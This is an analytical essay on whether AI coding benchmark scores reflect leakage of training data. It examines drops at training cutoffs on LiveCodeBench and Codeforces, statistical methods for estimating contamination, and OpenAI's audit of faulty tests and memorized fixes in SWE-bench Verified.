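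Difficulty ratings also don't measure changes in the tests. The conference version prints 16 randomly chosen programs for each period. Half of the programs for newer problems handle several separate cases in one input, while none of those for older problems do. Combining cases makes a test stricter, because the program must get all of them right. A program with an 80% chance of getting each case right has only an 11% chance of passing a test with ten independent cases. In the full data, the typical example input grew from 18 characters before the cutoff to 38 after. Part of GPT-4's fall could therefore come from the format of the tests, even if there was no leakage and the problems got no harder for people.

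More recent contests also show signs of drift. *LiveCodeBench Pro* tracked the Codeforces ratings of three models, and all three fell sharply in the latest rounds. OpenAI's o4-mini-high went from above 2,300 to around 1,900, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points to end near 1,400. Contest organizers may have begun to choose problems that exploit models' weaknesses, to stop contestants from cheating with AI. Such problems could be harder for models at the same human rating. Cheating could also cause drift, because problems that contestants solve with AI help would get ratings that are too low. Neither explanation has been tested, and a few rounds are a small sample.

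### LiveCodeBench's answer

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) scores a model only on problems from after its training cutoff, or after its release if the developer hasn't published a cutoff. It takes problems from regular contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and labels each with the date of its contest. New contests keep supplying problems, so the benchmark can be updated for newer models.

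The 2024 paper used 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024: 267 from AtCoder, 235 from LeetCode and only nine from Codeforces. Jain and colleagues left out the hardest problems, which almost no model of the time could solve. Problems had about 17 tests on average, and pass@1 was the average pass rate over ten programs per problem.

Some models' scores dropped suddenly on newer problems. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its 33-billion-parameter coding model in September 2023. The base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions, solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September. GPT-4o's scores fell on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onwards, just after its training cutoff. Codestral, from the French company Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

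A month of LeetCode contests supplied only about 18 problems, so small changes in score are weak evidence. Codestral's drop could be chance, but DeepSeek's is too large for that. DeepSeek's developers had also noticed higher scores on LeetCode contests from July and August, and they acknowledged possible contamination.

DeepSeek's sharp drop is unlikely to be due to LeetCode becoming much harder in September 2023, because GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable drop on the same problems. GPT-4 Turbo is the most useful comparison because its cutoff was April 2023, so all the problems were new to it and leakage would not cause a drop. However, *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found that grouping models by cutoff does not by itself identify contamination, so comparisons between models need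 care.

Claude 3's training cutoff was August 2023, so it could have trained on the first few months of problems, yet its scores didn't fall sharply on later ones. DeepSeek's and GPT-4o's scores dropped mostly on LeetCode problems and stayed fairly steady on AtCoder. Evidently, the fact that a problem was online before the cutoff isn't enough to raise a model's score on it.

Jain and colleagues also compared the models' scores on LiveCodeBench's easy problems with their scores on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. The smallest DeepSeek model trained to follow instructions scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the easy LiveCodeBench problems. Many other fine-tuned open models had similar gaps, while the leading commercial models scored about the same on both. Jain and colleagues suspect that the open models overfit HumanEval. But narrow training on short exercises would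 produce the same gap without any leaked solutions, and the two sets of problems are not matched for difficulty.

### The supply of new problems

Filtering problems by date works only if enough new ones remain. To compare all the models fairly, Jain and colleagues had to start from September 2023, which left 349 of the 511 problems. *LeetCodeDataset* (2025) counts about 350 new LeetCode problems a year and recommends testing on the last six to twelve months. If a model solves half of them, the margin of error is about seven percentage points with six months of problems and five with twelve. A longer period would reduce the margin but include older problems that the model may have seen.

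A benchmark that stops adding problems eventually can't test newer models on problems published after their training data end. *USA*, a September 2026 paper on training language agents, used LiveCodeBench's sixth release, which has 1,055 problems and ends in April 2025. All of these problems were published before Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data end, in January 2026.

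## Does a drop after the training cutoff prove memorization?

Models often score lower on problems published after their training cutoff, and researchers usually suspect that solutions to older problems leaked into the training data. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) studied forecasting tests, in which a model predicts past events whose outcomes the researchers already know. Leakage is a danger in these tests too, because the training data may describe the outcome. But they found the same kind of drop on questions whose answers could not have leaked.

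To rule out leakage, Zhang and Stadie tested each of five leading models only on questions that were settled at least 30 days after that model's training cutoff. The questions came from prediction markets and similar sites, so each also had a crowd forecast. A forecast's error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A model's score is the crowd's error minus the model's. If the crowd gave an event a 60% chance, the model gave it 80%, and it happened, the errors are 0.16 and 0.04, so the model scores 0.12.

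Zhang and Stadie then split each model's questions into an older and a newer half. GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 scored 0.044 to 0.061 higher on the older half, which is more than chance would explain. MiniMax-M3's gap, 0.017, could easily have been due to chance. Anyone who took a drop as proof of leakage would have wrongly concluded that four of the five models had memorized the outcomes.

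Zhang and Stadie attribute the gaps to recency. A model knows most about the world just before its cutoff, so it should predict the following weeks better than events a year later. When they tested all five models on the same short period, March to July 2026, every gap shrank to 0.017 or less. The gaps therefore depended on the period the questions covered, but this doesn't prove that recency was the cause, because the crowd could also have been harder to beat on the newer questions. Such a change in difficulty matters more for coding contests, which require little recent knowledge.

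### Why scores alone cannot identify leakage

Zhang and Stadie prove that more data would not solve this problem. They state the result for errors, but it is easier to follow for pass@1:

s = h + L

Here s is the share of problems from a given date that a model solves, h is the share it would solve without leakage, and L is what leakage adds. After the cutoff, L is zero, so s equals h. Before the cutoff, s equals h + L, and many combinations of h and L give the same s.

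Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems from before its cutoff and 40% of those from after it. All of these explanations fit:

| Older problems solved without leakage | Added by leakage | Newer problems solved | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 points | 40% | Newer problems are harder |
| 40% | 20 points | 40% | Leakage explains the whole drop |
| 30% | 30 points | 40% | Older problems were harder, so the drop understates leakage |

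Without further assumptions, leakage could account for anything from none of the 60% to all of it. Testing thousands more problems would measure the 60% and the 40% more precisely but would not show how much of the 60% comes from leakage.

The same reasoning applies when scores don't change. A model that solves 50% of both older and newer problems may have had no help from leakage. Or the older problems may have been harder, and the model could solve only 30% of them on its own but gained another 20 points from leaked solutions.

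The proof allows h to change over time in any way, but in practice we often know more about how it changes. For instance, rising difficulty is unlikely to explain why GPT-4's success on easy Codeforces problems ended so abruptly at its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie therefore go too far in calling the usual comparison "uninformative", but they are right that any estimate of leakage depends on an assumption about how scores would have changed without it. They propose two ways to make that assumption explicit and test it, both borrowed from economics.

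### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

Regression discontinuity uses the fact that leakage should stop at the cutoff, while difficulty usually changes gradually. The researcher takes problems published within a limited period before and after the cutoff and fits a separate trend to each group's scores. Each trend gives an estimate of the score at the cutoff, and the jump is the difference between the two estimates. If the earlier trend reaches 56% at the cutoff and the later one starts at 47%, the jump is nine percentage points.

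The drop at the cutoff measures leakage only if scores would have changed smoothly across that date without leakage. If a contest site made its tests stricter that same month, scores would drop with no leakage. Researchers can test the assumption by repeating the calculation at other dates, called placebo dates, where the drop should be close to zero.

A sudden drop in scores at the cutoff can also understate leakage, because problems published just before the cutoff had little time to spread online. The drop reflects leakage only among problems published near the cutoff, and older ones may have leaked much more.

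### Subtracting another model's decline

Difference-in-differences estimates the change in difficulty from a second model that has no training cutoff at the date in question. In this invented example, the problems fall on either side of model A's cutoff, and model B is the comparison:

| | Before A's cutoff | After A's cutoff | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Model B | 70% | 62% | 8 points |
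| A's extra decline | | | 7 points |

A's cutoff can't have caused B's eight-point decline, so we can use that decline to estimate how much harder the problems became. The remaining seven points of A's decline are the estimate of leakage.

The calculation assumes that A's score would also have fallen by eight points if nothing had leaked. The two models' scores must change by the same amount on newer problems, even if one model is better overall. If B was trained before any of the problems appeared, its scores include no leakage, and the result measures A's leakage across all the older problems in the test. B can also be a model trained after all the problems appeared. Its scores may then include leakage, but the effect doesn't change abruptly at A's cutoff, so the result measures A's leakage only on problems published near that date.

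A weak comparison model can create false evidence of leakage. If B solved 3% of the older problems, its score could fall by at most three percentage points, however hard the newer ones were. Nearly all of A's decline would then count as leakage. In one of Zhang and Stadie's forecasting tests, replacing GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the comparison raised the estimate for a Qwen model from 0.020 to 0.055, although neither figure was clearly above zero. A comparison model that solves nearly everything has a similar problem, because a moderate rise in difficulty may barely affect its score.

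### A test with planted leaks

Zhang and Stadie also tested whether these methods could detect leaks they had planted. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens, mixed with news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. One copy received documents that stated the outcomes, and the other received the same documents with the outcomes removed. At the date when the planted leaks ended, the jump was 0.052 for the copy that had seen the outcomes and 0.012 for the other. There was no clear jump at a placebo date 120 days earlier.

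The method detected the leak but overstated its size. The planted outcomes raised scores on the older questions by only 0.024 on average. Because 83% of those outcomes were "no", the model also learned to favor "no". This lowered its scores on the newer questions, where "yes" was more common. So a jump can combine a gain on older questions with a loss on newer ones.

For code, Zhang and Stadie assume that a model reproduces a memorized solution with probability w, and otherwise solves the problem with its usual probability p₀. Leakage then adds w(1 − p₀) to its chance of success. If w = 0.5, leakage raises the success rate from 90% to 95% on an easy problem and from 10% to 55% on a hard one. Leakage should therefore help most with hard problems, but Roberts and colleagues found that GPT-4's losses after its cutoff were mostly on easy ones.

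Both can be true if models memorize hard solutions less well. In the experiment with planted outcomes, among the questions with the most copies, the equivalent of w was about 0.5 for the easier questions and 0.16 for the hardest fifth. Solutions to contest problems may not follow this pattern, since a program is much longer than a yes-or-no answer.

### The results on LiveCodeBench

Zhang and Stadie applied the second method to published results for LiveCodeBench, using problems from May 2023 to April 2025. For each model, they compared average pass@1 in the 160 days before an assumed cutoff with the 160 days after it. They subtracted the average change for two stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-4o, the comparison included about 207 problems from before the cutoff and 194 from after it.

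These are the estimates in percentage points, with each model's own cutoff in bold:

| Assumed cutoff | GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024 version) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | **+9.0** | +1.7 |
| April 2024 | −5.0 | **+9.5** |
| May 2024 | −4.8 | +6.9 |
| July 2024 | −5.6 | −1.4 |
| September 2024 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| December 2024 | −2.9 | +12.8 |

Only the estimates at the models' own cutoffs were clearly different from zero. Claude's estimate of 12.8 points at December 2024 is very uncertain because the benchmark has no problems from the last part of the 160 days after that date. Its estimate of 6.9 points at May 2024 is unsurprising because that comparison uses mostly the same problems as the one for April.

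GPT-4o's result holds up fairly well. The estimated drop stayed between 8.4 and 10.0 points for periods from 100 to 300 days on each side of the cutoff, although it was clearly above zero only for periods of 160 days or more. Adjusting for the mix of easy, medium and hard problems gave a drop of 8.9 points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 16.6. The same adjustment lowered Claude's estimate to 7.9 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 15.6, so Zhang and Stadie treat Claude's result only as supporting evidence.

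DeepSeek-R1 is a questionable comparison model. Zhang and Stadie describe its cutoff as later than the last problem, but *Beyond Memorization* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) lists October 2023 for the original version and July 2024 for its update. Leakage in the comparison model would normally make GPT-4o's own leakage look smaller, and the estimate was almost the same with Gemini as the only comparison model (9.4 points) as with DeepSeek alone (8.6).

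A more serious concern is that these comparisons average over more than five months on each side, so they rely on the other models to correct for any change in problem difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 are much stronger than GPT-4o, and harder problems might lower GPT-4o's score more than theirs. If that explained the decline, GPT-4o should also have had positive estimates at other dates when the problems got harder, but all five of its placebo estimates were negative. Leakage is the best explanation for GPT-4o's extra decline, though the size of its effect is uncertain.

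We also can't tell from these results what GPT-4o's overall LiveCodeBench score would have been without leakage. Zhang and Stadie extended the trend in its scores after the cutoff back to the older problems, but the implied leakage ranged from −10.5 to +17.2 points depending on the curve and period they used. They also compared GPT-4o with the original GPT-4, which could not have trained on any of the problems, and got estimates between 14.5 and 16.8 points. They don't trust those figures either, because GPT-4's scores changed quite differently over time.

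### Newer models on the same problems

Zhang and Stadie then tested four newer models, with one program per problem, and compared them with DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax-M1:

| Model | Cutoff | Estimated leakage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | May 2024 | +0.5 points | −5.8 to +7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | July 2024 | +5.1 points | −1.3 to +11.5 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | −11.9 points | −18.5 to −5.1 |
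| Kimi-K2-0905 | December 2024 | −0.2 points | −7.8 to +7.5 |

None of these results is good evidence of leakage. DeepSeek's interval includes zero, and its estimates were higher at two placebo dates than at the documented cutoff (7.9 points at April 2024 and 10.3 at May). Zhang and Stadie suggest that solutions from spring 2024 leaked without a sharp break at the cutoff. The estimates would also fit an actual cutoff a few months before the documented one.

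The results also do not rule out leakage. The intervals for GPT-5-Mini and Kimi include leakage of about seven points near the cutoff, almost as much as the estimate for GPT-4o.

GPT-5's negative estimate must come from a poor comparison, because leakage on older problems should not produce one. Zhang and Stadie say that the comparison models improved more than GPT-5 on the later problems, but by their own formula that would give a positive estimate. A negative estimate means that the comparison models declined more than GPT-5 or improved less. Either way, the mismatch of 11.9 points is larger than the leakage they found in GPT-4o, so a poor comparison can easily hide or create an effect as large as GPT-4o's.

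Zhang and Stadie did find a jump in forecasting with a more recent model, GPT-5.5, whose cutoff is December 2025. They compared its scores with forecasts that GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1 had made before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at its cutoff (interval 0.057 to 0.124), while the largest jump at dates without a cutoff was 0.048. This is fairly strong evidence that leakage still affects recent models, but it doesn't show how much leakage adds to GPT-5.5's coding scores.

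### Rewriting makes the drop disappear

A drop can also disappear when the wording of the questions changes. For *Beyond Memorization*, Zhang and colleagues had language models turn theorems from mathematics and physics papers into 1,643 questions. A typical question gives the conditions of a theorem and asks for the formula it proves. The papers appeared between May 2023 and June 2025, and all eight models tested had cutoffs within that period. Six of the eight did slightly better on mathematics questions from papers published after their cutoffs than on those from earlier papers. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest decline, 5.2 points.

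Zhang and colleagues first concluded that generated questions requiring several steps of reasoning resist contamination. The published version of their paper, *Test of Time* (2026), is more cautious. It adds fill-in-the-blank questions based on the same papers, and the models' scores on these fell after the cutoff. A model trained on an abstract can often fill in a missing word, so the drop suggests that the older papers were in the training data. Scores on the generated questions didn't fall, which therefore doesn't show that the papers were absent from training.

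Zhang and colleagues then asked o4-mini to rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems from May 2023 to March 2024, changing the story, names and test values but keeping the algorithm and difficulty the same. GPT-4o and GPT-4 had shown a drop on the original problems, but the drop was no longer clear on the rewritten ones.

One explanation is that the models had memorized solutions together with the original wording and couldn't recall them once the wording changed. Another is that the rewriting changed how hard the problems were. The two explanations predict different scores, as this invented example shows:

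| | Older problems | Newer problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 60% | 40% |
| Rewritten, if this only blocks recall | 40% | 40% |
| Rewritten, if this only makes newer problems easier | 60% | 60% |

*Test of Time* presents the LiveCodeBench results only as a graph over time, without averages for the two periods, so it is hard to choose between these explanations.

An experiment with OLMo 2, a model with public training data, offers some support for the idea that rewriting blocks recall. Zhang and colleagues took 40 papers from the training data and made one fill-in-the-blank question and one generated question for each. They then estimated which training documents most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the generated ones. The generated questions seem to depend less on memory of the paper, although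 part of the difference may come from fill-in-the-blank questions sharing more words with it.

The rewriting may also have changed how difficult the problems were. Tambon and colleagues found that rewording a task can make models fail at something they had all solved, or solve something they had all failed. The rewriting here changed the tests too. If o4-mini got some of the expected outputs wrong, correct programs would have failed, and scores would have fallen on both sides of the cutoff. If a quarter of all problems had broken tests, for instance, scores of 60% and 40% would become 45% and 30%, and the drop would shrink from 20 points to 15 without any change in recall.

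GPT-4's results may be the best clue. The original GPT-4's training cutoff was long before the first of these problems, so leaked solutions should not explain a decline in its scores between 2023 and 2024. If Zhang and colleagues tested that version and rewriting the problems removed the decline, the rewriting must have changed something other than recall. Later versions of GPT-4 had later cutoffs, so for those the rewriting could have affected either recall or something else.

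A similar experiment with multiple-choice questions about dated news events also had an odd result. GPT-4 scored 1.04 points lower on events after its cutoff than on earlier ones, but 2.81 points higher when o4-mini had reworded the questions. GPT-4 can't have read about the later events in training, so the rewording may have made some answers easier to guess, or the change may be chance. On the reworded questions, GPT-4o-mini's drop shrank from 7.59 points to 4.99, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 2.65 to 0.62.

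The experiments with papers show that the wording of a question can determine whether leakage is visible. The LiveCodeBench experiment doesn't show that memorization caused the original drop. Models may also have seen the original problems even if their scores on the rewritten ones don't drop after the cutoff.

### How averages can hide a jump

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *InteractBench*, looked for a sudden drop in scores on a different kind of contest problem. In its 322 problems, the program must get some of the data by sending a limited number of queries to a judging program. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 80% of the easy problems and 37% of the hard ones.

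For six models, Li and colleagues calculated the average score on all problems from a given year onward, and then moved the starting year forward. The averages changed gradually, which they took as a sign that no single date had a decisive effect on the scores. But this kind of average smooths out sudden changes. Suppose a model solves 50% of the problems from each year until 2024 and 20% of those from 2025, with the same number of problems every year:

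| Year | Solved that year | Average from that year onward |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 50% | 44% |
| 2022 | 50% | 42.5% |
| 2023 | 50% | 40% |
| 2024 | 50% | 35% |
| 2025 | 20% | 20% |

A sudden fall of 30 points becomes a decline over four steps, the largest only 15 points. Grouping by calendar year can also hide a mid-year cutoff, and the method uses the same dates for every model instead of each model's own cutoff. The gradual curves make a very large effect at one date less likely, but they are weak evidence against leakage.

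### What a drop, a jump and a flat line can support

A drop shows that the model did worse on newer problems, whatever the cause. Even if nothing leaked, the newer score is usually the better guide to how the model will do on future problems of the same kind. But the size of the drop is not an estimate of leakage. GPT-4's 21-point fall on Codeforces, for example, may partly reflect stricter tests.

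A sudden drop at a model's own cutoff is much better evidence of leakage, provided that there is no similar drop at placebo dates or in suitable comparison models. GPT-4o's nine-point drop on LiveCodeBench and the older DeepSeek coding model's steep drop on LeetCode mostly meet this standard. The size of the drop is a rough guide to leakage near the cutoff, but it can't simply be subtracted from the score on a whole benchmark.

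If a model's scores stay flat across the cutoff, there may have been no leakage. But the older problems could also have been harder, with leaked solutions making up the difference, or the documented cutoff could be too early, with problems on both sides of it leaked. With a good comparison model, a flat result can still limit how much leakage near the cutoff is likely to have raised scores. For GPT-5-Mini that limit was about seven points, enough to change the order of two closely matched models.

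## Do scores on real software repositories reflect skill or memory?

Exercises and contest problems require a new program, but programmers spend much of their time changing existing ones. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, tests models on that kind of work. Each task comes from an issue, a bug report or request filed on GitHub for one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's files from before a programmer resolved the issue. It has to produce a patch, a set of changes to the code.

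The project's own tests then grade the patch. Some of these tests failed before the programmer's fix and passed after it, so they check whether the problem is gone. Others passed both before and after, so they check that nothing else has broken. The model doesn't see the tests, and its patch has to pass all of them.

Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair because the issues were vague or the tests rejected correct patches. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 tasks, selected after three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699. For the next year and a half, AI companies used this subset as their standard measure of progress in coding.

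### Famous projects, old issues and short fixes

SWE-bench Verified combines all three factors that can distort a coding score. Every task is in Python, one of the languages that models handle best. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found that nearly half of the tasks come from Django, a framework for building websites, and more than 80% come from five projects. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. The public code used to train a model therefore probably includes these projects, their later versions and many of the fixes.

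The tasks are also fairly easy. The engineers who reviewed them estimated how long each fix would take someone who knew the project:

| Estimated time | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | |

These estimates may be too low. When METR had engineers fix four of the tasks in the shortest group, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. But four tasks are too few to correct the estimates for all 500, and the engineers may not have known the projects.

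Some issues suggest a fix, which some researchers call a "solution leak". Brand and Denain disagree because real bug reports often include suggestions. A hint in the issue makes the task easier even for a model that has never seen the project, so it affects task difficulty and is not contamination.

These factors are hard to separate using the benchmark alone because its tasks are so alike. It has no tasks in other languages, very few long tasks, and no tasks from after the training cutoffs of recent models. A score also depends on the scaffold, the software that lets a model search files, edit them and run code. Brand and Denain report that a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7's score from 62.3% to 70.2%.

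### Why OpenAI stopped using it

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, and in February it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons: many of the tests were faulty, and some of the tasks had appeared in the models' training data.

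The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the issue didn't mention. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

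The tests are too narrow in a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is about Pylint ignoring type hints when it draws diagrams, but the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the issue. A model can fix the diagrams correctly and still fail because it called the function something else. A task from SymPy, an algebra library, has tests that are too wide. The programmer's change resolved three issues, and the tests cover all three, but the model sees only one.

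The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. If the other tasks are all sound, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty, or 16%. That is still above Brand and Denain's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. They had checked 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading agents had solved and judged 14 of them invalid.

If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best score was already close to that, so faulty tests may explain much of the slowdown. These faults make scores too low for a model that has never seen the tasks. They inflate scores only when a model remembers the tasks. For example, a model that remembers the name "get_annotation" can pass where an equally skilled model without that memory fails.

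### What the models remembered

OpenAI tested for such memories by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, tests and reference fix, and could vary its questions over up to 15 turns. Another model judged how much the answers revealed, and the strongest cases were also checked for signs that GPT-5 had given the answer away.

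Gemini's answer about a Django task is the clearest evidence of memory. Given only the task's ID, Gemini described the problem, which was that usernames could end in a line break, and gave the corrected pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change. It could hardly have inferred these details from the ID.

GPT-5.2 received an ID and part of another Django issue, which said that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It named the right file and function and produced the two lines that the programmer had added, including a check for a missing password that the excerpt did not mention. OpenAI calls this the exact reference fix, but the programmer had put the lines after the code that looks for a username under another name, such as an email address. GPT-5.2 put them before that code, where they would block some valid logins. It had evidently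 seen the fix, but its recalled version might not have passed the tests.

Claude's answer is weaker evidence than OpenAI suggests. Asked about a fix to Astropy, a library for astronomers, Claude named the file and function and quoted a comment and four lines of code exactly. But the fix deleted those lines, so a model taking the test would already have them in the code it was given, and the question already included the purpose of the fix. The answer shows that Claude had memorized part of Astropy's code, but not that it had seen the fix.

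### How much did memory add to the scores?

A model that can recite a fix must have seen it, but might have solved the task without having seen the fix. OpenAI does not estimate how many points memory added to any model's score or report how many of the 500 tasks produced strong evidence of contamination.

The closest thing to an estimate of how much memory raises scores comes from 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, although OpenAI had considered them almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new Django setting called "edit_only", which the issue did not clearly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the setting and included a correct guess that Django had added it around version 4.1. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 tasks only because it remembered such details, memory added 6.2 percentage points to its score.

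That figure could overstate what memory contributed, because GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the required names, or understate it, because memory may also have helped with tasks whose tests were fair. The 6.2 points also don't necessarily overstate the model's skill. It may have fixed all 31 bugs properly, in which case fair tests would have accepted its patches without the remembered names.

OpenAI nevertheless concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it during training. That may be true, but OpenAI did not make the kind of comparison needed to support it, such as checking the same models' scores on unseen tasks of equal difficulty. The Decoder, a news site, pointed out that OpenAI may also have a strategic interest, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. The faulty tests are reason enough to retire the benchmark, however much memory affects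 the scores. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice in July 2026, after its own audit found about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks broken.

### Do models do worse on less famous projects?

If models rely on memory of famous projects, they should do worse on obscure ones. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev, 2025) introduces two benchmarks that allow a rough test. SWA-Bench uses applications, while the original SWE-bench uses only libraries (code that other programs build on). SWEE-Bench uses a wide range of less popular projects, with a median of 365 GitHub stars, compared with about 16,000 for SWE-bench. Users give stars to projects they like.

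SWE-bench has only 12 projects partly because getting old software to run takes a lot of manual work. Vergopoulos and colleagues automated it with a language model that reads a project's instructions, installs library versions from the time of the issue, and tries to correct any errors. They then ran an agent called AutoCodeRover with three models on 535 tasks from each benchmark:

| | SWE-bench | SWA-Bench | SWEE-Bench |
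|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 12 | 44 | 366 |
| Average lines changed in the fix | 41 | 104 | 170 |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 10.2% | 15.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6% | 10.8% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.2% | 8.4% | 9.0% |

GPT-4o solved almost 40% fewer tasks on SWA-Bench than on SWE-bench, but the SWA-Bench fixes are also much longer. On SWEE-Bench, where the projects are far less famous and the fixes are even longer, it did nearly as well as on SWE-bench. This is some evidence that a project's fame does not greatly raise scores, at least for these older models.

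Vergopoulos and colleagues also compared tasks from before and after each model's training cutoff, which is October 2023 for the two OpenAI models and July 2024 for Haiku:

| Benchmark | Model | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Tasks after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWA-Bench | GPT-4o | 12.2% | 7.2% | 249 |
| SWA-Bench | GPT-4o mini | 9.4% | 7.2% | 249 |
| SWA-Bench | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11.0% | 9.1% | 44 |
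| SWEE-Bench | GPT-4o | 15.4% | 15.2% | 230 |
| SWEE-Bench | GPT-4o mini | 8.2% | 10.0% | 230 |
| SWEE-Bench | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6% | 9.8% | 102 |

All three models did worse on the newer SWA-Bench tasks, but only GPT-4o's drop was statistically significant. On SWEE-Bench no drop was significant, and GPT-4o mini did better on the newer tasks. Vergopoulos and colleagues conclude that the less popular projects are less prone to contamination.

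The numbers are too small to support much of this. If GPT-4o's true success rate on SWA-Bench had not fallen, a drop as large as the observed one would occur by chance about 2.7% of the time. But the table contains six comparisons, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be about 15%. The evidence for a difference between the two benchmarks is weaker still. GPT-4o's drop was 4.8 points larger on SWA-Bench, with a margin of error of about eight points, and Haiku's drop was larger on SWEE-Bench. As with contest problems, a drop after the cutoff could also mean that the newer tasks were harder.

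### Fix length matters more than stars

Vergopoulos and colleagues calculated rank correlations between features of a task and GPT-4o's success on it. A correlation of 0 means no association, and a negative correlation means GPT-4o tended to do worse when the feature was larger.

| Feature | SWE-bench | SWA-Bench | SWEE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed in the fix | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.40 |
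| Files changed in the fix | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.26 |
| Files in the fix that the issue names | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| GitHub stars | 0.07 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Age of the project | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.02 |

GPT-4o did worse when the fix was long and better when the issue named the files to change. A repository's number of stars made no clear difference on any of the benchmarks. Difficulty, measured by the length of the fix, therefore predicted success much better than popularity did.

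This doesn't rule out an effect of memory. Each correlation covers one feature without holding the others fixed, so if famous projects were also harder to work on, the effects of fame and difficulty could cancel out. Nearly all the projects in SWE-bench are famous, so there is little variation in fame to analyze. Stars are also a crude measure of exposure, because they are given to a whole project and don't show whether a particular fix was in the training data.

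### Finding the right file without seeing the project

Prathifkumar et al. (2025) tested memory more directly. They gave two Claude models the text of an issue and asked which files the fix had changed, without showing them the project. The issues came from SWE-bench Verified and two other collections from Python projects, BeetleBox and SWE-rebench. The models were six times better at finding the files in SWE-bench Verified than in the other two, and still about three times better when they also had a list of the project's files.

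A gap that large is hard to explain by chance, and it suggests that the models knew the SWE-bench projects unusually well. But a model could know a project well without having seen the task. An experienced Django developer could also guess which file handles usernames, and that knowledge is useful for work on Django. Issues that mention file names would also make the right file easier to guess, and they may be more common in some collections than in others.

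The distinction matters less for a company with private code. That code was not in the training data, so a model will have neither advantage. The results are a reason to expect lower scores on such code, but they don't show how much lower. Finding a file is only the first step, and an agent that can search the project should recover some of what it loses by not knowing the project beforehand.

Brand and Denain mention a contrary result from SWE-bench Multimodal, a version of SWE-bench whose issues include images. A model did better on issues from after its training cutoff, but they caution that the sample was small and that the newer issues may have been easier.

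### How tests can reward memory of names

A model can learn a name like "get_annotation" without seeing the benchmark's solution, because the name may also appear in the project's documentation or in any later version of the code. Removing the solutions from the training data therefore would not stop a model from learning it.

Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured how often tests require unstated names in *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark in which agents carry out 98 larger steps in the development of seven projects in five languages. The descriptions of these steps average 1,348 words, but many still leave out names that the tests require. Ding wrote a program that traces every name, file path and fixed text that a test depends on and checks whether an agent could have known it. In 25 of the 98 steps, at least one test depended on a name or path that agents were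 not told and could not infer.

In 35 published runs, the parts of a project whose tests relied on hidden names failed 80.6% of the time, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without such tests. The parts could still have differed in other ways, so Ding also withheld one hidden name at a time from the reference solution and reran the tests. In 126 of 128 cases the tests no longer compiled, so a solution that was right in every other respect would almost always have failed.

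The affected tests favored agents that reproduced the original names, but removing those tests barely changed the ranking of the agents. A faulty test can lower every agent's score without changing their order, so the ranking can be fairly reliable even when the scores are wrong. Agents may also reproduce a name because they guess a project's conventions well, so this advantage is not proof of memory.

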